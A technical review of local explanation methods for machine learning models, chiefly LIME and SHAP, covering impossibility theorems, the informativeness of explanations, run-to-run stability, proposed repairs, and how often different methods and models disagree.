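| Model | Images | Overlap of the top five |
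|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer | Small | 0.99 |
| Deepest of three small convolutional networks | Small | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | Full-size | 0.43 |
| InceptionV3 | Full-size | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means two or three patches in common. Chance would give about 0.05, so the relationship persists in large networks, but it is too weak for one method to replace the other. It fails completely for a random forest, because the output is constant within each box and the gradient there is zero.

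### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

The results so far describe LIME on particular kinds of model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from an attribution while assuming almost nothing about the model, such as whether slightly raising one feature would raise or lower the output.

Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A complete method's attributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data:

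$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

A method is linear in this sense if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, the method gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the small interval around the case the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to continue any behaviour inside that interval with straight segments outside it. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

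The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the case but have the same attribution. In a one-feature version, the case is $x = 0$ and the baseline consists of two examples, at −1 and 1. Between −0.2 and 0.2, one model outputs $0.5 + x$ and the other $0.5 - x$. Outside that interval, both models follow straight lines to 0.3 at −1 and at 1. Completeness then gives both the attribution $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, although at the case one model's output rises with $x$ and the other's falls. With more features, Bilodeau and colleagues reach the same result by letting the model's local behaviour depend on one feature and using the linear property.

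Since the same construction works for any attribution value, no rule for interpreting the attribution can be reliable. By the theorem, a rule's worst-case true-negative rate over models is at most one minus its worst-case true-positive rate, a bound that a coin flip also achieves. A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect.

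Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases, since training may rarely produce the worst model. For functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, they describe conditions under which the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test of whether a feature mattered locally or which way it pushed the output.

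The theorem does not cover LIME because LIME's coefficients are not complete. In the experiments, LIME and plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but every method performed close to guessing on images. The version of LIME tested did not use bins, used 100 perturbations close to the case and treated single pixels as features, so these results are weak evidence about the package's defaults.

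Narrower questions remain answerable. If the user asks only about an extremely small change, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. Suppose its output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. A test with $n$ random queries never raises a false alarm and finds the effect with probability at least

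$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries find it 92% of the time. Testing ten features jointly, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes about 20,000 queries to succeed 90% of the time, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Knowing $L$ makes this test possible but does not solve the problem with SHAP or integrated gradients, since the two models with equal attributions can obey the same limit. Answering the nurse's question in the alarm example takes only one query, which scores the record again with a normal lactate.

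### When an explanation excludes nothing

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proposes a minimum requirement for explanations of tabular models. A user starts with a class of models that might include the real one, for example all decision trees. The prediction for one case rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if it narrows the outputs that are possible on some other set of cases. If it is uninformative, every pattern of outputs that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it, for practically any finite dataset.

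Gradients fail this requirement for differentiable functions in general. One can bend any function that fits the prediction, in a tiny region around the explained case, until it has the reported gradient, without changing its output on a given finite set of other cases. Limiting how fast the slope can change helps, but limiting only the steepness doesn't, because the slope can still change abruptly. If the slope changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance, then by a standard result the output at distance $r$ is within $\kappa r^2/2$ of the gradient's straight-line forecast. With $\kappa = 2$ and $r = 0.1$, the forecast is off by at most 0.01.

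The proof for SHAP instead relies on the fact that a case's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the case. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of the other patients in a dataset into a tiny box that avoids those values, and then give each patient any output. A tree of limited depth has too few boxes to do this, so SHAP becomes informative. The negative result holds even for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution in these models, but that contribution is only one point on a curve that can take any values elsewhere. Someone with an additive model like the pneumonia model can look at the whole curve instead.

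Some explanations are informative because they cover a region of inputs. The nearest input with a different classification is informative for continuous functions and for trees of any depth, since everything closer must share the original classification. Practical search methods usually find an input with a different classification without proving that it is the nearest, and Günther and colleagues show that this isn't enough to make the explanation informative. An if-then rule is informative if it has no exceptions, but a rule that holds for 95% of the inputs it covers doesn't specify where the exceptions are, and they could surround the patient's own input.

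Günther and colleagues treat LIME only as a variant of the gradient. This doesn't fit the default version for tabular data, which averages the model's outputs over wide bins, but a similar argument probably applies. The coefficients depend on the model only through those averages, and narrow spikes in the model can change its outputs for individual patients while barely changing the averages.

Reading more explanations from the gradient, SHAP and the other methods that fail doesn't solve the problem. Any finite number of them still rules out nothing, because one can adjust the function around each explained case separately. This is a problem for judging an unrestricted model by a selection of explained cases, which submodular pick is designed to help users do.

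This standard is very strict, however, because it counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. Ordinary test results exclude nothing by that measure either, since a model whose output changes sharply enough between inputs can get every tested case right and do anything on the next one. Testing is still useful because it supports conclusions about probability. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their theory to future work, and they accept explanations as a heuristic for finding bugs, where a wrong lead does little harm.

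Testing a surrogate on random cases can bound how often it differs substantially from the model. Suppose an evaluator fixes a surrogate, draws 300 new cases at random from a stated neighbourhood, and finds that the surrogate's output is within 0.05 of the model's on all of them. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that larger disagreements affect fewer than 1% of the cases in that neighbourhood, however irregular the model is, although the next patient could still be one of those cases.

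## Does the same case get the same explanation twice?

The proofs about LIME mostly describe the values its coefficients approach as the number of perturbations goes to infinity. In practice, a run uses, say, 1,000 or 5,000 random perturbations, so a second run on the same patient can give different weights and even a different leading feature. An explanation can also change because the input changed slightly or someone chose other settings. Knab and colleagues group these causes, along with changes to the model, under one "stability issue", and note that a user who sees an explanation vary can't tell which cause is responsible. Separate tests can narrow down the cause.

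### A measure for each kind of change

The random draws depend on a seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator. To measure its effect, an evaluator runs LIME several times on the same input with different seeds and compares the lists of top features. The usual score is the Jaccard index,

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which divides the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. The index ignores order, and it is generous when there are few features to choose from. Any two lists of ten from a set of 12 features score at least 0.67.

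Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, compares whole rankings. Neither score registers a change in the weights that leaves the ranking alone. For that, Nanduri and colleagues use the spread of the coefficients over $K$ runs,

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\lVert w_k - \bar w \rVert}{\lVert \bar w \rVert},$$

where $w_k$ is the list of weights from run $k$ and $\bar w$ is the average list. If a typical run differs from the average by a tenth of the average's length, the score is 0.9.

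For a slightly different input, an evaluator can explain both inputs and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights,

$$\cos(w, w') = \frac{w \cdot w'}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert w' \rVert}.$$

This is 1 if the weights have the same proportions, even if all of them have halved. The comparison needs a baseline, because two runs on the *same* input also differ. Only a difference beyond that baseline comes from the input.

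With LIME's default bins for tables, most small changes to the input have no effect on the explanation, but a few change it a lot. When LIME explains a linear model, the skewed blood test whose bins have means of 1, 2, 4 and 9 gets a coefficient of zero for any patient in the third bin. If the patient is at the top of that bin, a tiny increase moves them into the fourth, and the coefficient becomes the model's slope times $9 - (1+2+4)/3 \approx 6.7$, although the model's output has barely changed. Some abrupt changes are correct, however, because a faithful explanation has to differ when the model itself behaves differently for two similar patients.

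Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, propose a way to measure how much an explanation depends on the kernel width. They explain the same input at two widths and divide the distance between the explanations by the difference between the widths. The score is the median of this ratio over 5,000 random pairs of widths, and a lower score is better because it means the explanation is less sensitive to the width. They used 1,000 perturbations per explanation to keep random variation between seeds from hiding the effect of the width.

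### Measurements from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed that LIME's explanations can be stable for linear models but are not always stable for non-linear ones. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, then looked for the causes of this instability, using artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region only three features determined the label. The researchers trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region.

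Different runs picked different features. In three of the regions, the features that the tree had used to divide the data also displaced the ones that mattered locally. For one of these points, Zhang and colleagues drew the perturbations from a range a tenth as wide, and LIME then picked the correct three features. The variation between runs therefore came from the seed, but the features LIME tended to find depended on the sampling range.

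The explanation also depends on what fills the removed image patches. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained photographs with six fills: five plain colours and each patch's own average colour. Even with more than 2,000 perturbations, the Jaccard index for the top-ranked patch stayed below 0.7, so the most important patch differed in more than 30% of comparisons.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how the seed affects explanations on medical data. (Their method is unrelated to the similarly named s-LIME, which weights all perturbations equally.) They explained one prediction of a random forest trained on breast tumour measurements, and two predictions of a neural network trained to predict sepsis from intensive-care records. They generated each explanation 20 times, using 1,000 perturbations each time. The table gives the average Jaccard index for lists of one to five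 features, under ordinary LIME and their repaired version.

| Features in the list | Tumour: LIME | Tumour: S-LIME | Sepsis, patient 1: LIME | Sepsis, patient 1: S-LIME | Sepsis, patient 2: LIME | Sepsis, patient 2: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
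| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

For the tumour, LIME always found the same two leading features, but their order varied. A score of 0.61 corresponds to one feature ranking first in 15 runs and the other in five. For the second sepsis patient, two lists of five features typically had only one or two in common. The sepsis network takes 25 measurements at each of 24 hours, which gives LIME 600 features. With 1,000 perturbations, there were fewer than two per feature. The package's default of 5,000 would probably have given more consistent explanations, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it.

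In their energy-systems study, Nanduri and colleagues (2026) applied the coefficient-spread score to LIME with ten runs per case. They found the explanations very consistent for their power-fault detector and more variable for a network that predicts buildings' energy use, especially near the boundaries between building types, which presumably means for buildings whose other features suggest a different type. They attribute the difference to the fault detector's smoother, nearly linear decision boundary. This is plausible, but they describe the LIME result only in words.

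The stability scores in that study, 0.998 for fault detection and 0.719 for energy use, measure how stable SHAP explanations are under small changes to the input, so they aren't evidence about how LIME's explanations vary with its random seed. They also show how much stability depends on the model, because a random forest trained on the same building data scored 0.982.

*Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, June 2026) tested LIME on four classifiers of network traffic with 32 features. The study combined three kinds of surrogate with five perturbation distributions and ran each combination 30 times with 5,000 perturbations. The average Jaccard index for the top ten features was as high as 0.9901, for a nearest-neighbour classifier with a decision-tree surrogate and perturbations from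 a Pareto distribution, which is heavily skewed. It was 0.7095 for a decision-tree classifier with the same kind of surrogate and bell-curve perturbations, which means that two lists shared roughly eight of their ten features, compared with about three for lists chosen at random.

In the 0.7095 case, the surrogate reproduced the classifier's outputs almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 1, but the features it identified still changed from run to run. Part of the reason may be that a deep tree can memorise the perturbations used to fit it, which raises $R^2$ without improving the explanation. LIME's usual ridge surrogate fitted one classifier poorly, with an $R^2$ of only 0.047 under bell-curve sampling.

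Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene recommend tree surrogates with Pareto or Beta perturbations. The evidence is thin because they explained only three traffic records, each from a different class. Changing the perturbation distribution also changes which inputs the explanation describes, so a steadier explanation may describe different classifier behavior. They also report cosine similarities, but these compare the surrogate's outputs with the classifier's, so they are a second measure of fidelity.

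### Why narrow kernels make it worse

LIME draws perturbed samples first, then weights them by how close they are to the case being explained. With a narrow kernel, most samples get almost no weight, so an explanation based on 1,000 samples can vary between runs as much as one based on ten.

Tan and colleagues consider an image with 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25. Under their distance measure, a perturbation with $m$ missing patches gets the weight $\exp(-m/\sigma^2) = e^{-16m}$. One missing patch reduces the weight to about $10^{-7}$, and ten reduce it to about $10^{-70}$. Since each patch is missing half the time, the chance that a perturbation lacks at most one patch is $21/2^{20}$, or about 1 in 50,000. A run of 1,000 perturbations will usually contain none of these. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pushes every coefficient towards zero, and their ranking is mostly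 noise.

On 100 photographs, each explained with ten seeds, the Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was about 0.4 at this width, even with more than 2,000 perturbations. Removing the kernel weights made LIME clearly more stable at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, while removing only the ridge penalty helped a little. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference.

Tan and colleagues used the package's default kernel width of 0.25 but combined it with Euclidean distance. With cosine distance, the package's default for images, a picture with half its patches missing keeps a weight of about 0.5. Their result is therefore more a warning about narrow kernels and mixed settings than a measurement of the package as most people run it.

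They also prove how many perturbations are enough. With $d$ patches, LIME's weights come within $\epsilon$ of their final values with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of perturbations is at least a constant times

$$\epsilon^{-2}\, d^{5}\, 2^{4d}\, e^{4/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta).$$

(They prove this version in the appendix; the main text states a looser one with $2^{8d}$.) The factor $2^{4d}$ multiplies the bound by 16 for each extra patch, and at 20 patches the factor is about $10^{24}$. Because this is an upper bound, that many perturbations are enough, but LIME may need far fewer. For LIME without the ridge penalty, Garreau and Mardaoui prove a bound that grows only as $d^7$, although it too becomes very large for narrow kernels.

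Tan and colleagues' bound for their method has no $2^{4d}$ factor, so they conclude that the method converges exponentially faster than LIME. Comparing two upper bounds can't establish that, because either could be far from the true requirement, but their measurements are better evidence.

### What each repair gives up

The simplest way to make explanations more consistent is to use more perturbations. Random error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many queries to the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves the same rate for a variant called C-LIME. It also proves that C-LIME's explanations are robust in expectation, which in practice requires a large number of perturbations. A hospital that needs an answer in seconds may not have time for that many. In an example from Zhao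 and colleagues, a limit of 20 seconds allowed only about 100 perturbations of a photograph, and three runs gave noticeably different explanations.

S-LIME decides how many perturbations to use as it goes. It builds the explanation one feature at a time, each time choosing the feature most correlated with the part of the model's output that the surrogate has not yet matched. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the two highest correlations and $\hat\sigma^2$ the estimated variance of the difference between them for a single perturbation. S-LIME accepts the leader if

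$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of perturbations and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk that a new run would reverse the order. The 2 is there because both runs are noisy. If the gap is too small, S-LIME estimates how many perturbations would settle the matter and starts again. For example, if the gap is 0.5 times the square root instead of 1.645 times, it needs $(1.645/0.5)^2 \approx 11$ times as many.

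If two features were equally important, S-LIME would keep adding samples forever, so it caps the number, at 10,000 for the tumour data and 100,000 for sepsis. When it estimates that it needs more samples than the cap allows, it makes one last run without the test, and the guarantee no longer holds. The alarm model has such a tie, because high lactate and low pressure have exactly the same effect. Either is equally likely to rank first at any sample size, and an accurate explanation would report them as tied. The test also covers only one comparison at a time, so the chance of getting the same list of five features again can be lower than 95%.

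GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling by drawing perturbations near the input more often and giving them all equal weight, so none are wasted. Tan and colleagues found that it gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 perturbations, while LIME was still unstable with 2,000. In the version closest to LIME, each patch is missing with probability $1/(1 + e^{1/\sigma^2})$. The table shows this probability and the Jaccard index that Tan and colleagues report for the top 20 patches with 1,024 perturbations.

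| Kernel width | Chance that a given patch is missing | Jaccard index, top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.772 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.725 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.661 |

The near-perfect score in the first row is suspect. If the software follows the formula, almost all of the 1,024 perturbations are identical to the original photograph, so the surrogate has nothing to learn from. All the patches would get equal weights, and the program would break the ties the same way each time. Removing each patch once would measure the effect of removing single patches with only $d$ queries and no randomness.

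Another version of GLIME adds Gaussian noise to the input, so it needs no fill colour. Its Jaccard index was about 0.91 at all four widths. However, its explanations describe how the model responds to noise rather than to the removal of part of the picture.

BayLIME combines the perturbations with prior knowledge, meaning an estimate of the weights made beforehand. In the simplest case, with one feature and equally weighted perturbations, the result is

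$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha n}\,(\text{prior estimate}) + \frac{\alpha n}{\lambda + \alpha n}\,(\text{LIME's estimate}),$$

where $\lambda$ expresses confidence in the prior and $\alpha$ the precision of the new data. With 100 perturbations and $\lambda/\alpha = 20$, the prior has a 17% share. With $\lambda/\alpha = 200$ it has 67%. The prior doesn't vary with the seed or the kernel width, so a larger share makes the explanation steadier in both respects. In tests with 200 repeated explanations, BayLIME without any prior knowledge was no more consistent than LIME.

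Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad". In one experiment, though, a poor prior still helped. They explained image networks containing a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer, and took the prior from a tool designed to locate such patterns. For one network, the locations the tool proposed were close to the pattern but missed it completely. BayLIME's average overlap with the true pattern was 0.406, compared with 0.385 for LIME.

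DLIME, which Zafar and Khan introduced in 2019, removes the random draws. It sorts the training records into clusters, finds the cluster that best matches the patient, and fits the surrogate to that cluster's records. The same patient then always gets the same explanation, but DLIME needs the training data, which an outside assessor may not have. Zhou and colleagues add that the clusters depend on the size of the dataset and that there may be few records near the patient. Chance also partly determines which records are in the training data. Another year's patients would produce different clusters, much as a second draw of similar people changed the top feature in 8% of Burger's cases.

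### Repeatable explanations that are wrong

Fixing the seed also makes every run identical, which helps an accident investigator reproduce a recorded explanation, but it doesn't make the explanation more certain. In the tumour example, a fixed seed would put the same feature first every time, without showing that about a quarter of other seeds reverse the order. A developer who preferred the less common order would have a 94% chance of finding it within ten tries. The record should therefore include both the seed and the results from other seeds. Even if 20 runs with different seeds agree on the top feature, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

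For images, the patches can vary as well. To isolate the noise from sampling, Tan and colleagues fixed the seed of the program that divides each picture into patches. An evaluator who wants to know how much a user's explanation might vary should let both the patches and the samples change.

Zhang and colleagues treated consistency as a reason for trust when they studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They had no access to the tool, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk labels and ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk cases. The same five features, including race and age, came up consistently in both. The researchers called these explanations trustworthy and thought it probable that COMPAS uses demographic features. But the forest could have learned to use race as a stand-in for something else in COMPAS, the substitution Rudin warns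 about, and repeating LIME on the forest would not reveal that.

More perturbations can make a misleading explanation more repeatable. In the alarm example with rare findings, LIME's default sampling gives fever slightly more weight than high lactate or low blood pressure, although fever matters least to the patient's score. A very large sample ranks fever first every time, whereas noise in a small sample may sometimes put lactate or blood pressure first.

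## Do LIME, SHAP and other methods agree?

The main alternative to LIME is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Both methods fit a weighted sum to a model's outputs on perturbed versions of an input, but they can rank the features differently or give the same feature weights with opposite signs. Sometimes they disagree because one explanation is wrong, but they can also disagree when each correctly describes a different aspect of the model.

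### Dividing the credit for a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, illustrate SHAP with a made-up sickness score. The score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, if the fever is counted first, it adds 5 and the cough then takes away 3. In the other order, the cough adds 5 and the fever takes away 3. Each symptom's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, $(5-3)/2 = 1$, and the two values add up to the patient's score of 2.

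A LIME surrogate fitted only to this patient and the two neighbours with one symptom each would give each symptom −3, because removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. Both answers are correct. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for the score, their responses matched SHAP much more closely than LIME, but someone who wanted to know what happens when the cough clears up would need the −3.

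With $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other weighted sum of on/off features has three properties:

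- The attributions, plus a base value, add up to the prediction.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

Computing the formula directly takes $2^M$ combinations. Kernel SHAP gets the same values from LIME's regression by dropping the complexity penalty and replacing the kernel. A perturbation that keeps $k$ of the $M$ features gets the weight

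$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to perturbations that keep all the features or none, which forces the surrogate to match the model in both cases. With ten features, a perturbation that keeps nine gets a weight of 0.1, one that keeps five gets 0.0014, and one that keeps a single feature gets 0.1. LIME's kernel gives that last perturbation the least weight.

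For the "and" rule in the alarm model, with the fever present throughout, the score is 0.8 with both findings and 0.2 otherwise. Kernel SHAP must therefore start at 0.2 and give the two findings weights that add up to 0.6. Either finding alone adds nothing to the score, so the regression minimises $\phi_L^2 + \phi_P^2$ and gives each finding a weight of 0.3, the same as LIME's wide weights.

The kernel matters more if the findings are rare. Suppose each of the three occurs independently in 10% of the training records, and SHAP fills in unknown findings from those records. SHAP then gives lactate and pressure about 0.30 each and fever 0.09. LIME's default settings gave 0.08, 0.08 and 0.10, so LIME ranks fever first and SHAP ranks it last. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, found that replacing LIME's kernel with the Shapley one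 could reverse the direction of an effect in a decision tree with ten features.

SHAP divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and a patient's is 15%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4 and medication subtracts 1, which together make up the 5-point gap. LIME's weights describe how the output responds to changes around the case, and they need not add up to any particular total.

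### Rules, smallest changes and slopes

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, explains a prediction with an if-then rule. The rule $A$ must hold for the case $x$, and the model's classification must nearly always stay the same for perturbations $z$ that satisfy it:

$$\Pr\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z) = 1\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the classification. A saliency map shows the gradient, usually for every pixel of an image. Gradients can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the model is $1 - e^{-5x}$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034.

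The table applies each method to the alarm patient, with the alarm sounding above 0.4.

| Method | Question | Answer for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, narrow kernel | How does the score respond when one finding changes? | Lactate 0.6, pressure 0.6, fever 0.1 |
| SHAP, rare findings | How do the findings account for the gap from the average score? | Lactate 0.30, pressure 0.30, fever 0.09 |
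| Anchors | Which findings are enough to keep the alarm on? | High lactate with low pressure |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would stop the alarm? | Normal lactate, or normal pressure |
| Gradient | How fast does the score change if a measurement moves slightly? | Zero for all three, unless a value is exactly at its cut-off |

### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen them disagree. Because 24 said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, the researchers measured disagreement by comparing the top features, their order and their signs.

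Four of the six measures compare the top $k$ features. Feature agreement is the share of these features that appear in both lists. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Suppose one method's top three features are lactate (+), pressure (+) and fever (+), and another's are lactate (+), fever (−) and age (+). Feature agreement is 2/3, and the other three measures are 1/3. The last two measures compare whole rankings, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs in the same order.

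One study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite order (a negative correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features. For a news article classifier, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. Random variation between LIME runs probably explains little of this, because the researchers raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much.

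LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on photographs, where both used the same patches. Feature agreement was 0.95, sign agreement 0.92 and signed rank agreement 0.82. The rank correlation was only 0.001 between two gradient methods that scored single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input). These scores depend on the length of the lists. Two random lists of five from the seven COMPAS features would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average.

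Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed and one came from Kernel SHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. They chose gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, in only 7.0% of its disagreements. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed a measure such as fidelity.

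Choosing between conflicting explanations by intuition is dangerous when the purpose is to find a model's faults. If one method shows asthma lowering a patient's predicted risk and another leaves asthma out, a doctor will probably prefer the second explanation and miss the fault.

A later comparison on the same credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), had a similar result. Several versions of SHAP produced the same top ten features, and six of them were also in LIME's top ten. If the study used all 20 features, two random lists of ten would share five on average.

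### The same patient, a different model

Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, applied the same explanation methods to four models trained on the same data. The models used ten features of 1,500 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to identify those who had had a heart attack. Their accuracy was similar, but SHAP ranked body mass index last for the decision tree and logistic regression, seventh for the support vector machine and third for boosted trees.

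The signs of LIME's weights also changed between models. For one person, alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in logistic regression and the support vector machine, and against it in the other two models. Body mass index counted towards a heart attack only in the boosted trees. The models also gave this person different probabilities, so each explanation may be right about its own model, but a doctor can't conclude from any of them whether alcohol raised this person's risk.

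A larger study, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), compared different models' SHAP explanations for cases that the models classified identically, across 24 datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. On census data, sex was among the top three features for logistic regression but not for boosted trees, so the result of a fairness audit could depend on which model a company had picked.

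Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, partly because retraining boosted trees with new seeds left the rankings exactly the same. That comparison is weak because the software's default settings use no random sampling, so the seeds probably produced identical models. "Identical" classification also means only that the models gave the same yes-or-no answers, and they could still differ in how they respond to changes.

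In a check on five of the datasets, LIME showed a much smaller gap between model types than SHAP did (0.08 compared with 0.26). *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 27 almost equally accurate models of wine quality. LIME ranked the same feature first for practically every model and wine, while SHAP's top feature varied more between models. The paper concludes that the models share a true top feature. LIME's broad sampling may instead smooth away real differences between models, as it did with the random forest's boundary in the experiment by Laugel and colleagues.

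Correlated features make such differences likely. Suppose two blood measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are almost always equal. The models $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ then make nearly the same predictions for real patients, and small chance variations in training can determine which one results. LIME and Kernel SHAP normally vary the features independently, so they attribute the prediction to the first measurement, the second, or both, depending on the model.

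*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared SHAP's feature rankings across 50 models trained on breast tumour data. The largest perimeter and the largest area, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons. For three other pairs, the rate was between 28% and 42%. Each ranking can be faithful to its own model, but when a study trains only one model, chance determines whether perimeter ranks above area.

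Salih and colleagues found that most of their heart-attack features were correlated, including high cholesterol and body mass index. They warn that SHAP may give a low score to a feature strongly linked to the disease because another feature already carries the same information. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) adapts Kernel SHAP to account for correlations, much like the observational approach that Chen and colleagues tested. The explanations of $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ would then agree, but they would no longer show which measurement each model uses.

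### Different questions or wrong answers?

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only if the methods define absence, baseline and neighbourhood in the same way. Otherwise, it reflects their different definitions. Krishna and colleagues, however, saw disagreement increase with model complexity, and suggest that different methods may produce "differently false explanations" of complex models.

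A model with known workings shows that explanation methods can give opposite signs even when each describes the model correctly. Suppose a patient's score is $f = 10x$, where $x$ averages zero, and one patient has $x = -1$. SHAP gives −10 because the low value puts this patient's score 10 below average. The gradient is +10 because raising $x$ would raise the score. LIME also reports a positive slope if the user switches off its quartile bins.

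Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data fit this pattern. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both report slopes, agreed strongly with each other. So did gradient × input and integrated gradients, which both multiply slopes by a feature's value or its distance from a baseline. Every pairing across the two groups disagreed strongly, so much of the disagreement in that study probably arose because the methods measure different things.

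Some explanations are wrong by any standard, though. Guided backpropagation, a kind of saliency map, changes little when researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers, so it can't show what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey list no published result of that test for LIME or Kernel SHAP. But LIME has given zero weight to a feature that a linear model uses heavily.

Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that LIME and SHAP explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines, and then measuring each method's sampling error. Only a disagreement that survives these checks counts as substantive. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows why sampling error matters. Patel kept a random forest fixed, rounded ages into bins before the forest received them, and explained the same 120 predictions with both methods.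 SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its run-to-run variation in all six versions of the experiment, while LIME's did so in only two. This does not necessarily show that LIME is more robust, because it was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs, which would hide a change of the same size.

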